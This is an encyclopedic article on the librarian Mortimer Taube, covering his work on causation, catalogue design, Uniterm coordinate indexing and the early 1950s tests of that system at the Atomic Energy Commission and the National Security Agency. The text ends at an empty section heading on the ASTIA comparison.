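# Mortimer Taube: philosopher, librarian and founder of Documentation Incorporated

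## From a philosophy doctorate to the Library of Congress

Mortimer Taube (1910–1965) was an American librarian, trained as a philosopher, who became a leading figure in documentation, the mid-century name for organising and retrieving scientific and technical literature. Librarians know him chiefly for coordinate indexing, in which users combine separate index terms when they search, and for Documentation Incorporated, the company he founded in the early 1950s. In 1961 he published a book against the idea of "thinking machines". The scholar Shunryu Colin Garvey treats it as criticism of artificial intelligence by someone who worked in information processing.

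Taube came from Jersey City, New Jersey. According to the biographical note *Mortimer Taube* (1998), from an online index of information science pioneers, he earned a BA in philosophy at the University of Chicago in 1933. He then went to the University of California, Berkeley, where he earned a PhD in 1935 and a certificate of librarianship in 1936. He worked in college libraries before joining the Library of Congress in 1944. He spent the late 1940s on government research reports and then went into business. He died of a heart attack on 3 September 1965, aged 54. By then, *Current Biography* had called him the "Dewey of mid-twentieth century librarianship", after Melvil Dewey, who invented the decimal classification.

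Taube's degrees and first book show that his interest in philosophy began early, although some accounts of his life date it to his later years.

### The book on causation

Taube's *Causation, Freedom and Determinism* (1936) appeared the year after his doctorate. In the subtitle, he called it an attempt to solve "the causal problem" by studying its origins in the seventeenth century. The journal *Philosophy* listed it among its new books in a notice headed *Causation, Freedom, and Determinism* (1937), which gives its length as 262 pages, its publisher as George Allen & Unwin in London, and its price as ten shillings.

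Of the three terms in the title, causation is the relation in which one thing brings about another. The encyclopedia article *Determinism, a historical survey* defines determinism as the thesis that for everything that happens there are conditions such that, given them, nothing else could have happened. Freedom, in this debate, is a person's power to choose or act in a way that earlier conditions have not already settled. Philosophers disagree about whether to define freedom this way, and their disagreement is close to Taube's subject.

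The book has roughly two parts, a re-examination of the history and a positive theory of causation that grows out of it. The historical chapters cover the seventeenth-century arguments for determinism, the relation of science to determinism, and the scepticism of David Hume. Hume held in the eighteenth century that when one billiard ball strikes another, we observe one event and then the next, but never a power or necessity connecting them. According to the publisher's summary, Taube found in this history an ambiguity in the meanings of "causation" and "determinism" that carries over into the meaning of "freedom".

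For example, a woman might see clouds and take an umbrella. In one sense of "cause", seeing the clouds caused her choice because it helped bring the choice about. In a stricter sense, her choice had a cause only if, by a law without exceptions, the same earlier conditions would always produce the same choice. A philosopher who shifts from the first sense to the second has slipped from an uncontroversial remark about clouds to determinism. "Free" is ambiguous in the same way. A free choice might be one that nothing brought about, which sounds more like an accident than a choice, or one that no exceptionless law fixed in advance, which can still have causes in the first sense.

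Whether Taube drew the line exactly there has to be inferred from his chapter titles. The last, "Freedom and Uniformity", suggests that he set freedom against the strict regularity of nature rather than against causation as such. An earlier title, "The Perception of Causal Efficacy", borrows a phrase from A. N. Whitehead, who argued in the 1920s that people directly experience one thing acting on another and that Hume had overlooked this. If Taube followed Whitehead, his positive theory was that we perceive causal power rather than merely infer it, but a borrowed phrase is weak evidence that he did.

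Bertrand Russell (1912) had blamed confused vocabulary before Taube did. In *On the Notion of Cause*, he argued that the word "cause" had such misleading associations that philosophers should stop using it. Like Taube, he traced confusions about determinism to mistaken ideas of causality. Taube, however, kept the word and tried to repair it.

Showing that determinists have used "cause" in two senses damages any argument that depends on confusing them, but not a determinism stated without the word. The encyclopedia definition above refers only to conditions and what could happen given those conditions, so whether that thesis is true does not depend on what people in the seventeenth century meant by "cause". The case for freedom therefore had to rest more on the positive theory in the second part of the book than on the history.

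### Buying books at Duke

After Berkeley, Taube worked as a teaching fellow and as a librarian at several colleges. Later accounts list Mills College, Harvard, Duke, Chicago and Columbia among the places where he taught or worked, but give no dates, and he may have done some of the lecturing in later years. Documents from the time confirm only the Duke post. The journal *College & Research Libraries* identified him in December 1940 and June 1941 as head of the Order Department of Duke University Library, which buys the library's books.

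Both issues carried articles by Taube about what a library should buy. In the first, a polemic called *Libraries and Research*, he complained that university libraries were spending their money on rarities with no use in teaching or research. His example was an imaginary book, *Letters to His Son at College* by George Spelvin (a stock false name in the American theatre). The book is privately printed as a Christmas present for business friends, but nobody wants to read it and it is later thrown out as junk. Dealers then rediscover it as rare Americana, and a hundred libraries bid against one another for it because it has a rare imprint, touches on the history of education and is by a local author.

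Taube granted that any scrap of paper might one day serve a historian, since Egyptologists have learned much from shopping lists. But he argued that Egyptologists must reconstruct a civilisation from few remains, while historians of the modern United States have far too many. The modern scholar's task, he wrote, is "not one of preserving materials but of eliminating them." He proposed that libraries stop treating scarcity as a measure of value, prefer the latest edition to the first, and refuse manuscripts that scholars had already edited well. He also wanted a national committee to publish a list of authors whose works existed in definitive editions, so that librarians could tell research material from collectors' pieces. In support, he cited a case from Duke, where a dealer had offered the library, at a very high price, a run of the newspaper in which Karl Marx's comments on the American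 Civil War first appeared. The library declined only because someone happened to know of a cheap reprint.

The second article is cooler, and the philosopher shows in it. Taube, in *The Theory of Book Selection*, placed the buying of books under the general theory of value, beside ethics and aesthetics, and separated the description of how librarians choose from the question of how they ought to choose. He then distinguished five criteria:

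- additive value, which a book has simply by making the collection larger;
- reference value, its use for looking things up;
- critical value, its merit in the judgement of competent readers;
- documentary value, its use to a historian as evidence;
- monetary value, its price.

He called these independent variables. Nobody can deduce a book's place on one scale from its place on another, although the scales may turn out to correlate. A dime novel can have no critical value and high documentary value. It may cost more than a classic because few people kept such novels.

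The claim that the five kinds of value are independent holds better for some than for others. Taube observed that libraries with enough money assume that everything has documentary value, which makes documentary and additive value the same in practice. He also admitted that monetary value was a convenience, a common denominator for many minor reasons (autographs, bindings, first editions) that he saw no hope of listing. He promised to stop treating monetary value as independent as soon as anyone managed to list them.

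In the article, Taube discussed documentary value and referred readers to a 1939 article by Marcel Godet on libraries and documentation, so he knew the European discussion of the field years before he worked in it. Three years before he went to work at the Library of Congress, he also judged in the article that about half of its books would never be used, and that no scholar or committee would dare to say which half.

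### Subject catalogues and the technical report

At the Library of Congress, Taube's problem changed from which documents to keep to how people could find them. American libraries in the 1940s used catalogues of three-by-five-inch cards. A cataloguer wrote a description of each book, chose one or more subject headings for it, and filed a copy of the card under each heading. A subject heading is a fixed word or phrase from an approved list, which keeps two cataloguers from filing similar books under "airplanes" and "flying machines". A reader who looks under the wrong word depends on a cross-reference card, which someone must have written in anticipation of that mistake. A "see" card leads from a word the library does not use to the one it does, and a "see also" card leads from one heading in use to a related one.

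This worked tolerably for books, which arrive at a steady rate on subjects that mostly have settled names. It worked less well for technical reports, the research papers that laboratories, contractors and agencies issue outside the journals, often under security restrictions. The war had produced them in enormous numbers. In *The Bibliography of Scientific and Industrial Reports*, Thompson (1947) described hundreds of thousands of research documents by Allied and Axis scientists that had never circulated because they were confidential. In June 1945 President Truman ordered their release through a new Publication Board, and in August a further order added captured enemy information to the Board's work (Orne, *Library Division of the Office of the Publication Board*). New research also continued, and by the early 1950s American organisations were issuing about 150,000 technical reports a year.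 Fitzgerald, director of libraries for the Army's Quartermaster General, concluded in *Special Librarian and Technical Progress* in 1946 that technical literature needed tighter control and that librarians had to marshal data faster.

The Library of Congress took on part of this burden through its Science and Technology Project, which Taube headed from 1947 to 1949. He had come to the Library in 1944, by later accounts as assistant chief of its general reference and bibliography division. VIAF, a file that national libraries share, lists two titles under *Taube, Mortimer, 1910-1965* that would fit this position: a manual for the Library's bibliographers and an advisory committee's report on descriptive cataloguing. The Project worked for the Office of Naval Research. Its staff wrote abstracts of reports submitted by government contractors and issued the abstracts on catalogue cards and in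 a loose-leaf bulletin, the *Technical Information Pilot*.

In *The Planning and Preparation of the Technical Information Pilot* (July 1948), Taube described how the Project produced catalogue cards, a bulletin and a cumulative index from one typing. A typist put the catalogue entry and abstract in a four-by-five-inch area and the subject headings in the right-hand margin. Staff photographed the cards six at a time, at three-quarters size, and printed catalogue cards from the plate. They then remounted the typed cards so that each one covered its neighbour's headings, reduced the result by 35 per cent and printed the bulletin. Every three months they laid out the small cards again, covering both headings and abstracts, to make a cumulative index that listed each report under all of its headings. Because the headings were in the margin, a clerk could circle one to show where a card belonged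 instead of retyping it at the top.

It is a clever piece of production engineering, but Taube's sample entries show that readers could still miss a report if they looked under a subject the cataloguer had not chosen. Report U29, from a Standard Oil laboratory, concerned the ignition of mixtures of isobutane and air at low pressure. Its card has only the heading "Combustion (Spark ignition)", so an engineer who looked under isobutane would find nothing. Report U9, on improving the capsules in sensitive altimeters, is listed in the specimen index under "Aneroid chambers" and "Copper alloys", but the index has no entry or cross-reference for altimeters. A report on German propellers went under "Propellers (Aerial) — Germany", which suits a reader who starts from propellers but not one who starts from Germany.

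More headings would have helped all three readers. But each extra heading meant another card to file and another entry in every quarterly index, so a project with thousands of reports had good reason to use few of them. In 1948 Taube accepted the headings, writing that the Project needed them to file its cards and cumulate its indexes.

The codes at the head of the bulletin's entries, by contrast, run in sequence regardless of subject. U28 concerns spark plugs, U29 combustion and U30 antennas. Taube explained that the letter and number identify a report uniquely, while a separate letter in front (R for U29) gives its broad subject class. U29 thus serves as an accession number, the serial number a library gives a document on arrival, which doesn't indicate its subject. Such a number takes no thought to assign and almost no room to write.

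### The defence and atomic energy posts

According to the biographical note, Taube was also a member of the Research and Development Board of the Department of Defense (then called the National Military Establishment) in 1948. The Board coordinated research across the armed services and guided the Central Air Documents Office, which collected and distributed reports on aeronautics. The Board's formal members were a chairman and two representatives from each service, so a civilian librarian more probably sat on one of its committees or panels, though no document from the time shows which position Taube held.

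In the spring of 1948, Taube also published his *Memorandum for a Conference on Bibliographical Control of Government Scientific and Technical Reports* in *Special Libraries*. "Bibliographical control" means keeping the lists and indexes that help people find out that a document exists and obtain it. The *Pilot* shows why several agencies might want to confer about it. Its index lists two atomic energy reports without abstracts and notes that the Department of Commerce would abstract them in its own bibliography. One report could pass through the lists of three agencies, each with its own headings and form of entry. According to the biographical note, Taube was among the first to argue for common procedures and joint effort among such services.

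He next moved to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the wartime bomb project and its papers. According to later accounts, he was deputy chief of its Technical Information Service, which had to organise the project's scientific records and publish what security allowed. The dates are uncertain, but he presumably held the post between the end of his work on the Project in 1949 and the founding of his company.

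His main publication of this period dealt with another weak point of the catalogue, the author. Readers often value a technical report as the work of a laboratory, and cataloguers call such a body a corporate author. The idea was old in English-speaking libraries but far from universal. Guerrini (2003), in *Corporate bodies from ICCP up to 2003*, traces the first codified entries for corporate authors to the 91 rules that Antonio Panizzi drew up for the British Museum. French libraries long treated the publications of organisations as anonymous and entered them under the first word of the title, which, according to *Corporate Authors and the Cataloguing of Official Publications*, often kept readers from finding them.

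The Anglo-American code recognised corporate authors, but it required a cataloguer to establish the correct form of a body's name and its place in a hierarchy, and to enter a government body under the name of its country. For a report from the "Aeronautical Engine Lab., Naval Air Experimental Station, Phila." (the form in the *Pilot*), this could take longer than reading the abstract. In *The Cataloging of Publications of Corporate Authors*, Taube (1950) proposed a new set of rules. The twenty-page paper appeared in the January issue of the *Library Quarterly*, although some bibliographies date it to April. Jacobs (1952), in *'Whodunnit'*, wrote that its purpose was to reduce the time and effort that the code required. The *Pilot* entries, which begin directly with the laboratory's name, suggest that Taube had been working along these lines since at least 1948.

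Seymour Lubetzky, a cataloguing theorist at the Library of Congress, debated the proposal with Taube in print in 1950 and 1951, and Jacobs used it as the starting point for an account of how a British government research library handled the same problem. Simpler author entries helped readers who already knew which laboratory had done the work, but readers who knew only the subject still had to guess the heading.

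## How Uniterm indexing works

Taube avoided the guessing by not composing headings. On 4 September 1951, he presented "Coordinate Indexing of Scientific Fields" in New York at an American Chemical Society symposium on mechanical aids to chemical documentation. According to History of Information's *Mortimer Taube Develops Coordinate and Uniterm Indexing Systems*, he defined coordinate indexing as breaking a subject field into separate terms and allowing "the combination of these terms in any order", so that indexers and searchers can be as general or as specific as they like.

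A subject heading such as "Combustion (Spark ignition)" joins two ideas before any reader has asked a question. In a coordinate index, the indexer lists the ideas separately and the searcher joins them. IBM's *Index Organization for Information Retrieval* (1961), a primer for designers of data-processing systems, illustrates the difference with two documents on zirconium. One is a brief account of the metal's tensile strength at high temperature, and the other is a large report that tabulates all its known physical properties. A cataloguer would file the brief account under "Zirconium – Physical properties – Tensile strength – High temperature" and the large report under "Zirconium – Physical properties". An engineer who looks up the longer heading finds the brief account and misses the report, which has more of the data he wants. In a coordinate index, a search on the same four terms finds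 both documents, but only if the indexer has also listed "tensile strength" and "high temperature" for the large report.

Uniterm, a contraction of "unit term", was Taube's version of coordinate indexing for cards and pencil. He insisted on distinguishing the two. Randall (1954), in *Practicality of Coordinate Indexing*, criticised the system from the standpoint of an aeronautical librarian, and Taube complained in reply that Randall had confused coordinate indexing, a general method, with one manual application of it.

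### Posting and searching

Documentation Incorporated set out the procedure in its *Installation Manual for the Uniterm System of Coordinate Indexing*. The Armed Services Technical Information Agency (ASTIA), the US military's report library, published the manual in October 1953.

The librarian gives each new document an accession number, makes an ordinary catalogue card with its author and title, and files the card by number. The indexer then picks single words that describe the document. For a report on the icing of air ducts in aircraft, the words might be AIR, DUCTS and ICING, but perhaps not AIRCRAFT, which would apply to too many documents in an aeronautical library to be useful. On the first 45 cards that ASTIA sent out with Uniterms on the back, Randall counted four to twelve words per report, with an average of eight.

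A second, alphabetical file has one card for each word, with the word at the top and ten columns below it, headed 0 to 9. To post the document, a clerk pulls the card for each of its words, or makes one if the word is new, and writes the accession number in the column that matches the number's last digit. Report 233 goes in column 3 of the cards for AIR, DUCTS and ICING. The cards have no room for titles or abstracts, but a five-by-eight-inch card holds 500 numbers.

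Suppose that the three cards now read as follows.

| Column | AIR | DUCTS | ICING |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 190 | |
| 2 | 12 | | |
| 3 | 233 | 233 | 33, 233 |
| 5 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 8 | 78 | 78 | |

A searcher who wants reports on the icing of air ducts lays the AIR card beside the DUCTS card and notes the numbers they share: 45, 78 and 233. He then compares those numbers with the ICING card, which leaves 45 and 233, and looks up those two on the catalogue cards to identify the reports. Taube stressed in his reply to Randall that searchers should always compare two terms at a time, then compare the result with the next term, rather than spread out every card at once.

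The columns save much of this labour. Two numbers can match only if they end in the same digit, so the searcher compares each column only with the same column on the other card. Two cards with a hundred numbers each make 10,000 possible pairs. If the last digits are evenly spread, each of the ten columns holds ten numbers per card, which leaves 100 pairs per column, or 1,000 in all. Posting documents as they arrive also keeps the numbers in each column in ascending order. Even so, IBM's primer describes matching by eye as tiring, and as "blind", because the searcher sees no titles until the end.

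In mathematical terms, each card lists a set of documents, and the search finds the intersection of the sets, the members they have in common:

AIR ∩ DUCTS ∩ ICING = {45, 233}

The order of the terms does not affect an intersection, and adding a term can shrink the result but never enlarge it. Searchers therefore add a term when they find too many reports and drop one when they find too few.

Searchers can also use the same cards for "or" and "not" questions. Perry, Kent and Berry (1955), in *Mechanised Literature Searching*, called the three operations the logical product ("and"), the logical sum ("or") and the logical difference ("not"). A search for AIR or ICING finds every report posted under either term: 12, 33, 45, 78 and 233. Requiring DUCTS as well leaves 45, 78 and 233. A search for AIR and DUCTS but not ICING finds only 78. "Not" is the riskiest operation because it removes every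 report that an indexer posted under ICING, even one mainly about something else with a single chapter on ice.

General works are also hard to find. In IBM's example, a library posts every document about any breed of dog on the card DOGS, so a reader who wants one general book on dogs gets the numbers of every document on breeds, training and diseases as well. Indexers usually dealt with this by adding a card headed GENERAL, which the reader could combine with DOGS.

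### Free and bound terms

The company's staff had trouble following the instruction to use single words. Gull (1953), in *Alphabetic Subject Indexes and Coordinate Indexes*, described how he and his colleagues at Documentation Incorporated began converting catalogue cards that the Library of Congress had made for the Office of Naval Research. The first was for report U23, which had the headings "Microwaves – Absorption" and "Power meters". MICROWAVES and ABSORPTION could go on separate cards, but "power meters" was harder. If they kept the phrase, they would need a cross-reference for readers who looked under "Meters, Power". If they split it, POWER and METERS would each be vague, though a searcher could recover the meaning by combining them. They split it, but other phrases seemed harder to split, and Gull admitted to "indecision and inconsistency" as the work went on.

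Taube, Gull and Irma Wachtel published their solution in October 1952. Every word in the system has its own card. If a word has occurred in only one phrase so far, its card also shows the rest of that phrase.

Gull illustrated the rule with computers. A library receives a report on digital computers and has nothing else on computers or on anything digital. The indexer makes two cards, headed "Computers, Digital" and "Digital computers". Later a report on analog computers arrives. The word "computers" now appears in two phrases, so the indexer shortens the first card's heading to "Computers" and makes a new card headed "Analog computers". The heading "Digital computers" is shortened to "Digital" only when the library receives a report on some other digital device.

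A word is a bound term while it is tied to one phrase and becomes a free term once it is used outside that phrase. With the longer heading, the searcher knows that every number on the card concerns digital computers and does not need to compare the card with a second one. The indexer also does not have to decide whether a phrase is "really" a unit, because under this rule that depends on the contents of the collection.

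Other writers used "bound term" differently, for a phrase that indexers should never split. IBM's example is "radio frequency", which a library might have to keep apart from RADIO and FREQUENCY. With these terms, someone does have to decide which phrases to bind, and the decision is permanent. In *A Study of Coordinate Indexing*, an account of trials by librarians serving the Atomic Energy Commission, Warheit (1955) remarked that these bound terms were just ordinary subject headings under another name. That seems right, since a library that used many of them would bring back the fixed phrases that Taube had set out to remove.

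### What happens to cross-references

Many of the cross-references in a traditional catalogue exist because the words in a heading must be put in one particular order. The names of three metals in an alloy can be listed in six orders, so a cataloguer who files a report under "Copper-tungsten-zinc alloy" must either write cross-references from the other five or accept that some readers will not find the report. In a sample of the Library of Congress cards, Gull needed 97 cross-references for every 100 headings, although some of those linked synonyms or related subjects.

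A Uniterm index needs no cross-references between different word orders, since COPPER, TUNGSTEN and ZINC each have a card and the searcher can start with any of them. Gull demonstrated this with his other sample, from ASTIA's document centre in Dayton, where cataloguers wrote "Computers, Digital" for what the Library of Congress called "Digital computers". Merging the two sets of subject headings would have meant rewriting many of the cards in one set. After conversion to Uniterms, the two indexes merged easily. They had 815 and 771 terms, with 372 in common, so the combined index had 1,214.

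The procedure does not bring synonyms together. A report on air intakes may answer a question about air ducts, but nothing puts its number on the DUCTS card. The searcher has to think of INTAKES, look up that card as well, and collect the report numbers from both. In an ordinary catalogue, a "see" card would have directed him from one term to the other. Related words scatter reports in the same way. In ASTIA's cards, Warheit found that a thorough search for filaments also had to include CATHODES, and one for crystals had to include CRYSTALLOGRAPHY and QUARTZ.

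Gull and his colleagues hoped to eliminate cross-references, and their sample may have made this look easier than it was. They took their Uniterms from existing subject headings, in which cataloguers had already chosen one word from each group of synonyms. An indexer who works directly from reports has to work with whatever words the engineers used. Even in the sample, the staff controlled the vocabulary slightly by putting METEOROLOGY and METEOROLOGICAL on a single card.

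Splitting phrases also produced cards that few readers would think to consult. Warheit's list of such terms includes HIGH, HALF, ULTRA, VERY and the letter B.

### How false drops arise

A false drop is a document that is indexed under all the search terms but does not relate them as the searcher meant. Suppose report 310 deals with the corrosion of aluminium and the density of uranium. A clerk posts 310 on four cards: ALUMINIUM, CORROSION, URANIUM and DENSITY. An engineer who wants to know how uranium corrodes compares URANIUM with CORROSION, finds 310 on both, and sends for a report with nothing on his subject. This happens because the cards do not record which of a report's terms belong together.

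The example resembles a real difficulty. Uranium corrodes easily, so reactor engineers encase it in other metals. Warheit pointed out that a report on the corrosion of a casing metal often gave some properties of uranium, but not how uranium itself corrodes. Randall gave the example of a search for bronze bearings, which would retrieve a report on the wear of steel bearings in a bronze housing.

The number of possible searches grows quickly with the number of materials in a report. If a report describes *n* materials and gives one distinct property for each, a searcher can pair any material with any property, which makes *n*² possible searches. Only *n* of these match what the report contains, so *n*² − *n* are false. With three materials, six of the nine pairs are false, and with ten, ninety of the hundred are.

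These are pairs that somebody could search for, and a false pair does harm only when somebody does. The formula is therefore little help in estimating how often a real user would meet a false drop. Taube relied on this point in his reply to Randall. He said that he had always recognised the problem in theory, but that in the company's own studies it was too rare to be serious. Outside testers soon disputed this claim.

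Warheit was amused that Documentation Incorporated and its critics used the same mathematics. The company counted the possible arrangements of words to show how hard it was for a cataloguer to choose the right heading, and the critics counted combinations to show how many false drops to expect. One critic, Jack Morris, made up a group of 36 reports that five Uniterms could cover, then combined the terms in every intelligible way he could find. He got 92 valid references, 81 false drops, and 66 combinations he considered confused or far-fetched.

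This matters more in some collections than in others. In a library of short reports on scattered subjects, few documents share enough words to be mistaken for one another. Warheit expected the most trouble from long technical treatises in a narrow field, because each needs many Uniterms and they all draw on the same small vocabulary. The Atomic Energy Commission's reports fit that description, so the system was likely to look worse at the Commission than in a general engineering library.

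Some false drops have other causes. A search for copper-zinc alloys also finds reports on copper-tungsten-zinc alloys, because those reports carry both words. In other cases the words belong together, but the index doesn't show which thing acts on the other. IBM noted that the terms PAINT, BACTERIA and EFFECT fit a report on what paint does to bacteria as well as one on what bacteria do to paint. Users tried various fixes, such as numbering the sections of a report separately, but the weakness was inherent in the method. Uniterm indexing dropped the word order and prepositions that made subject headings hard to find, but these had also carried part of the meaning.

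### Predecessors and priority

The idea of letting searchers combine terms predates Taube. Ledley (1959) wrote in *Tabledex* that it had "long been known" in indexing, and he offered a way to compare the systems that use it. He pictured a large table with a row for each document, a column for each word, and a mark wherever a word applies to a document. A library can cut this table into cards by row or by column.

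In W. E. Batten's earlier system, each card represents a column of Ledley's table. The card stands for a term, and each position on it stands for a document. The indexer punches a hole at the document's position on the card of every term that applies. To search, the user stacks the cards for the terms he wants and holds them up to a light, which shines through wherever all the cards have a hole. Librarians called this "peek-a-boo". A Uniterm card is also a column of the table, with written numbers in place of holes, and the search logic is identical. Perry and colleagues therefore described Batten's cards, and similar ones at the National Bureau of Standards, as earlier forms of Taube's approach.

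A searcher using Batten's cards can compare any number of terms at a glance, while a Uniterm searcher has to read numbers and work through the terms in pairs. But a punched card has a fixed number of positions, and a library that outgrows them must start a second set. A Uniterm file needs no punch, and when a card is full the clerk adds another.

The principle is older than either man's work. Around 1900, Johns Hopkins Hospital kept a card for each disease, listing the case numbers of patients who had it, and doctors could compare two cards to find patients with both diseases. The ten-column card also had a precedent in the work of Paul Otlet, a founder of the documentation movement in Europe. By 1959 some documentalists were complaining that supporters of term cards had presented a rediscovered idea as new, and one estimate put Batten fifteen years ahead of Taube, which would place Batten's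 system in the mid-1930s. He had certainly described it in print by 1951, the year of Taube's paper, in a chapter of the handbook *Punched Cards*.

Calvin Mooers, an American contemporary of Taube's, gave each document its own card. According to *Zator Company*, an entry on his firm in an online index of information science organisations, he invented this method, Zatocoding, in the summer of 1947. Each index term has a code made up of several notch positions along the card's edge. Mooers chose the codes at random and let them overlap, so that a small card could hold many terms. The user passes needles through the deck at the positions for the terms he wants, and the cards with notches there drop out. A few wrong cards also drop, because the notches for their other terms happen to include the full code for the term he wants. Mooers's false drops came partly from the coding, whereas Taube's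 came only from the terms. A Zatocoding search also has to cover the whole deck, while a Uniterm search involves only the cards for the words in the question.

Taube and Mooers also disagreed about what a term was. Mooers's "descriptors" stood for ideas that the makers of an index had defined in advance for their own collection. Uniterms were words that an indexer could take from a report without first defining them. In *Wanted*, Mooers later dismissed the building of thesauruses (lists of approved terms and their relations) as a "neo-uniterm aberration", which he thought was based on the mistaken belief that lists of words could be used to discover the meanings in texts.

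This reliance on ordinary single words, with the 1952 rule for phrases, is the part of Taube's system most likely to have been new. It let a library start indexing with only cards and a pencil, without first drawing up a list of headings. The biographical note *Mortimer Taube* credits him with giving coordinate indexing "currency and practical applicability", and cites the information scientist Wilfred Lancaster's view that he provided the "real impetus" to modern methods of retrieval. Both judgements are compatible with Batten's priority, since they concern Taube's role in spreading the method and making it usable, not in inventing it.

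## What early tests found about Uniterm

The first published figures on Uniterm came from Taube's own staff. Gull converted the subject headings of 1,750 reports to Uniterms. The two sample catalogues needed 5,143 cards between them, and the merged Uniterm index needed 1,214. The average report had 1.89 subject headings before the conversion and 3.75 Uniterms after it.

Both comparisons make Uniterm look better than it was. The count of 1,214 leaves out the catalogue cards that a Uniterm library also files by accession number. Adding one such card per report brings the Uniterm total to 2,964 and cuts the saving from 76 to 42 per cent. The rise in index terms comes largely from splitting phrases. "Power meters", for example, is one heading but two Uniterms. When Gull counted cross-references along with headings, the old catalogues had 3.61 ways to reach each report, almost as many as the 3.75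 Uniterms. He still preferred Uniterms, because a cross-reference only sends the reader to another card.

In a further trial with 200 of the reports, Gull took extra terms from titles and abstracts, which raised the average to 6.24. He did not go back to the reports themselves because he assumed this would cost too much in any large collection. He never measured how many useful reports a searcher could find, and wrote that this comparison was still to come.

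### The Atomic Energy Commission trials

Librarians at the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories ran their own tests after a proposal to adopt Uniterm for the Commission's reports. In 1955 Warheit, who headed the library department at Argonne National Laboratory, concluded from these tests that the change would be a step backwards. He and his colleagues had taken their samples of known answers from their existing detailed subject catalogue, so he admitted that they could not tell whether Uniterm would find reports that the catalogue missed.

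Warheit first estimated the labour, assuming that a clerk could file 60 cards or post 40 accession numbers an hour. For every 100 new reports, the ordinary catalogue needed 843 cards, which would take 14.05 hours to file. A Uniterm index needed only 508 cards but also 855 postings, which together would take 29.82 hours.

In a reply printed after the article, Taube said that his own staff posted between 120 and 180 numbers an hour by hand. Warheit had calculated that Uniterm would break even at just over 150 an hour. At Taube's rates, the Uniterm index would take between 13 and 16 hours per 100 reports, about as long as the ordinary catalogue. Warheit's conclusion that Uniterm would double costs therefore depends on his slow posting rate, but Taube's figures don't support the large saving in work that Uniterm's advocates had promised. Neither calculation includes the indexers' time, which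 Warheit expected to be shorter with Uniterm.

The main test of retrieval took place at Los Alamos. Three librarians indexed about 500 reports, but the two clerks who did the posting fell behind and finished only 200. Other librarians and some scientists then asked questions that those 200 reports could answer. They got many false drops and failed to find some of the reports.

The librarians went through the 200 reports to find out why. They judged 23 to be adequately indexed, all about concrete matters such as design or fabrication. They tried to fix the indexing of the other 177 by controlling synonyms, restoring phrases, and dividing 39 of the reports into 334 separately numbered sections. This made 99 more usable. Of the rest, 45 still caused trouble and 33, or 16.5 per cent of the sample, remained impossible to find.

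Taube complained that Warheit had written of a series of studies but had taken most of his figures from this one test. The table printed with Taube's reply supports his complaint. Warheit gave several percentages as results from "one test" or "one test sample", and they match lines in the Los Alamos table.

Taube also objected to the indexing. The Los Alamos librarians had taken terms from titles, abstracts and contents lists without reading the reports, and had largely ignored synonyms. They believed they were following his rules, but he answered that the company had never published such rules, and that its manual allowed indexing from a title and abstract only when a library was converting existing catalogue cards. This is a good objection to the figure for lost reports, since Warheit himself traced some of the losses to subjects that the title and abstract did not mention. But reading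 every report was the step Gull had thought too expensive, and it would have used up some of the time Uniterm saved.

The loss of 16.5 per cent is also hard to judge without knowing how many reports an ordinary catalogue would have lost. A British test offers one comparison. In 1954 R. G. Thorne of the Royal Aircraft Establishment and Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield, tried Uniterm on 200 papers, with Cleverdon indexing and Thorne searching. According to Warheit, they got about one false drop for each relevant item and missed 15 per cent of the items they wanted. With their existing catalogue, arranged by the Universal Decimal Classification (a scheme that gives each subject a number), they missed 50 per cent. Cleverdon later called the experiment trivial, and it was very small, but it suggests that the Los Alamos losses were not unusually high for the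 time.

The Commission's strongest evidence concerned false drops. Librarians at one laboratory counted how many of their catalogued reports on the corrosion of three other metals would also turn up in a Uniterm search for the corrosion of uranium. They found 102 among 300 cards on aluminium, 44 among 200 on zirconium and 70 among 250 on stainless steel, a total of 216 false leads against 175 valid references. More than half of the results would have been useless, even before counting copper, tin and other metals.

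Other subjects gave much better results. In a similar check on alpha particles, a little over 2 per cent of the references were false leads to gamma radiation. Warheit called his chosen subjects "a very severe test" and said they were not average samples. He defended the choice because the laboratories depended on these subjects, so a system that failed on them would be of little use.

### A working index at the National Security Agency

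By January 1956 the library of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, had indexed more than 70,000 documents with Uniterms. Sanford and Theriault (1956), in *Problems in the Application of Uniterm Coordinate Indexing*, reported that the system worked and that they knew of no other way to control so many documents so quickly and cheaply. They ran the index and so had an interest in its success, but they described its problems frankly. Their starting point differed from Warheit's because the agency had at least 200,000 reports scattered among several dozen office collections and no professionally made catalogue for Uniterm to compete with.

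Their figures on vocabulary support one of Taube's arguments. He had told Warheit that posting would speed up as the vocabulary settled, and that a test with 200 reports and 910 new cards could not show this. At the agency, the first 1,000 documents produced about 1,000 Uniterms. Growth slowed sharply at about 8,000 terms and had nearly stopped by 40,000 to 50,000 documents. Beyond 10,000 terms, the staff needed to add only very specific items such as trade names and equipment designations.

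However, the two men agreed with Warheit about posting. Clerks got in one another's way, made errors that were hard to detect, and had to stop work whenever someone wanted to search. Sanford and Theriault wrote that the bottleneck had threatened to collapse the whole system. They solved it with punched cards. A typist punched a card for each term of each document, and at the end of the week a machine sorted the cards by term and number. A clerk could then take the card for AUTOMOBILE and post all of that week's documents on automobiles at once, in the right order. All the punching took one typist two hours a day.

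They also changed the indexing. They dropped the distinction between free and bound terms, because nearly every bound term eventually became free and the intermediate step only added work. Where several words expressed a single idea, they kept the phrase. They merged synonyms and put "see" and "see also" references on the cards from the start, because they had found no other satisfactory way to handle near-synonyms. When a document dealt with part of a larger machine or process, the indexer listed the larger subject first. At Los Alamos, reports had been lost partly because such terms were missing.

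They added a small triangle, the Greek letter delta, to terms that readers could combine the wrong way round. With the mark after GERMANY, the terms GERMANY, IMPORTS and FRANCE meant German imports from France, not French imports from Germany. They needed few of these marks and found the annoyance from false drops negligible.

Careful indexing explains some of the difference from Los Alamos, but the documents probably mattered too. Sanford and Theriault's example was a catalogue of spare parts for windscreen wipers, whose terms can hardly combine to mean anything else. Warheit described a chemical report on eleven elements, with six other terms that could each apply to any of them. Each term actually applied to only one or two elements, so at least 54 of the 66 possible pairs were false.

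Sanford and Theriault had no valid way to measure how completely their index retrieved information. They could say that it had never failed to produce a document someone knew existed, and that their users seemed pleased. But a person who already knows of a document has a good idea which words to look under, and users don't complain when a search misses useful reports they have never heard of.

### The ASTIA comparison

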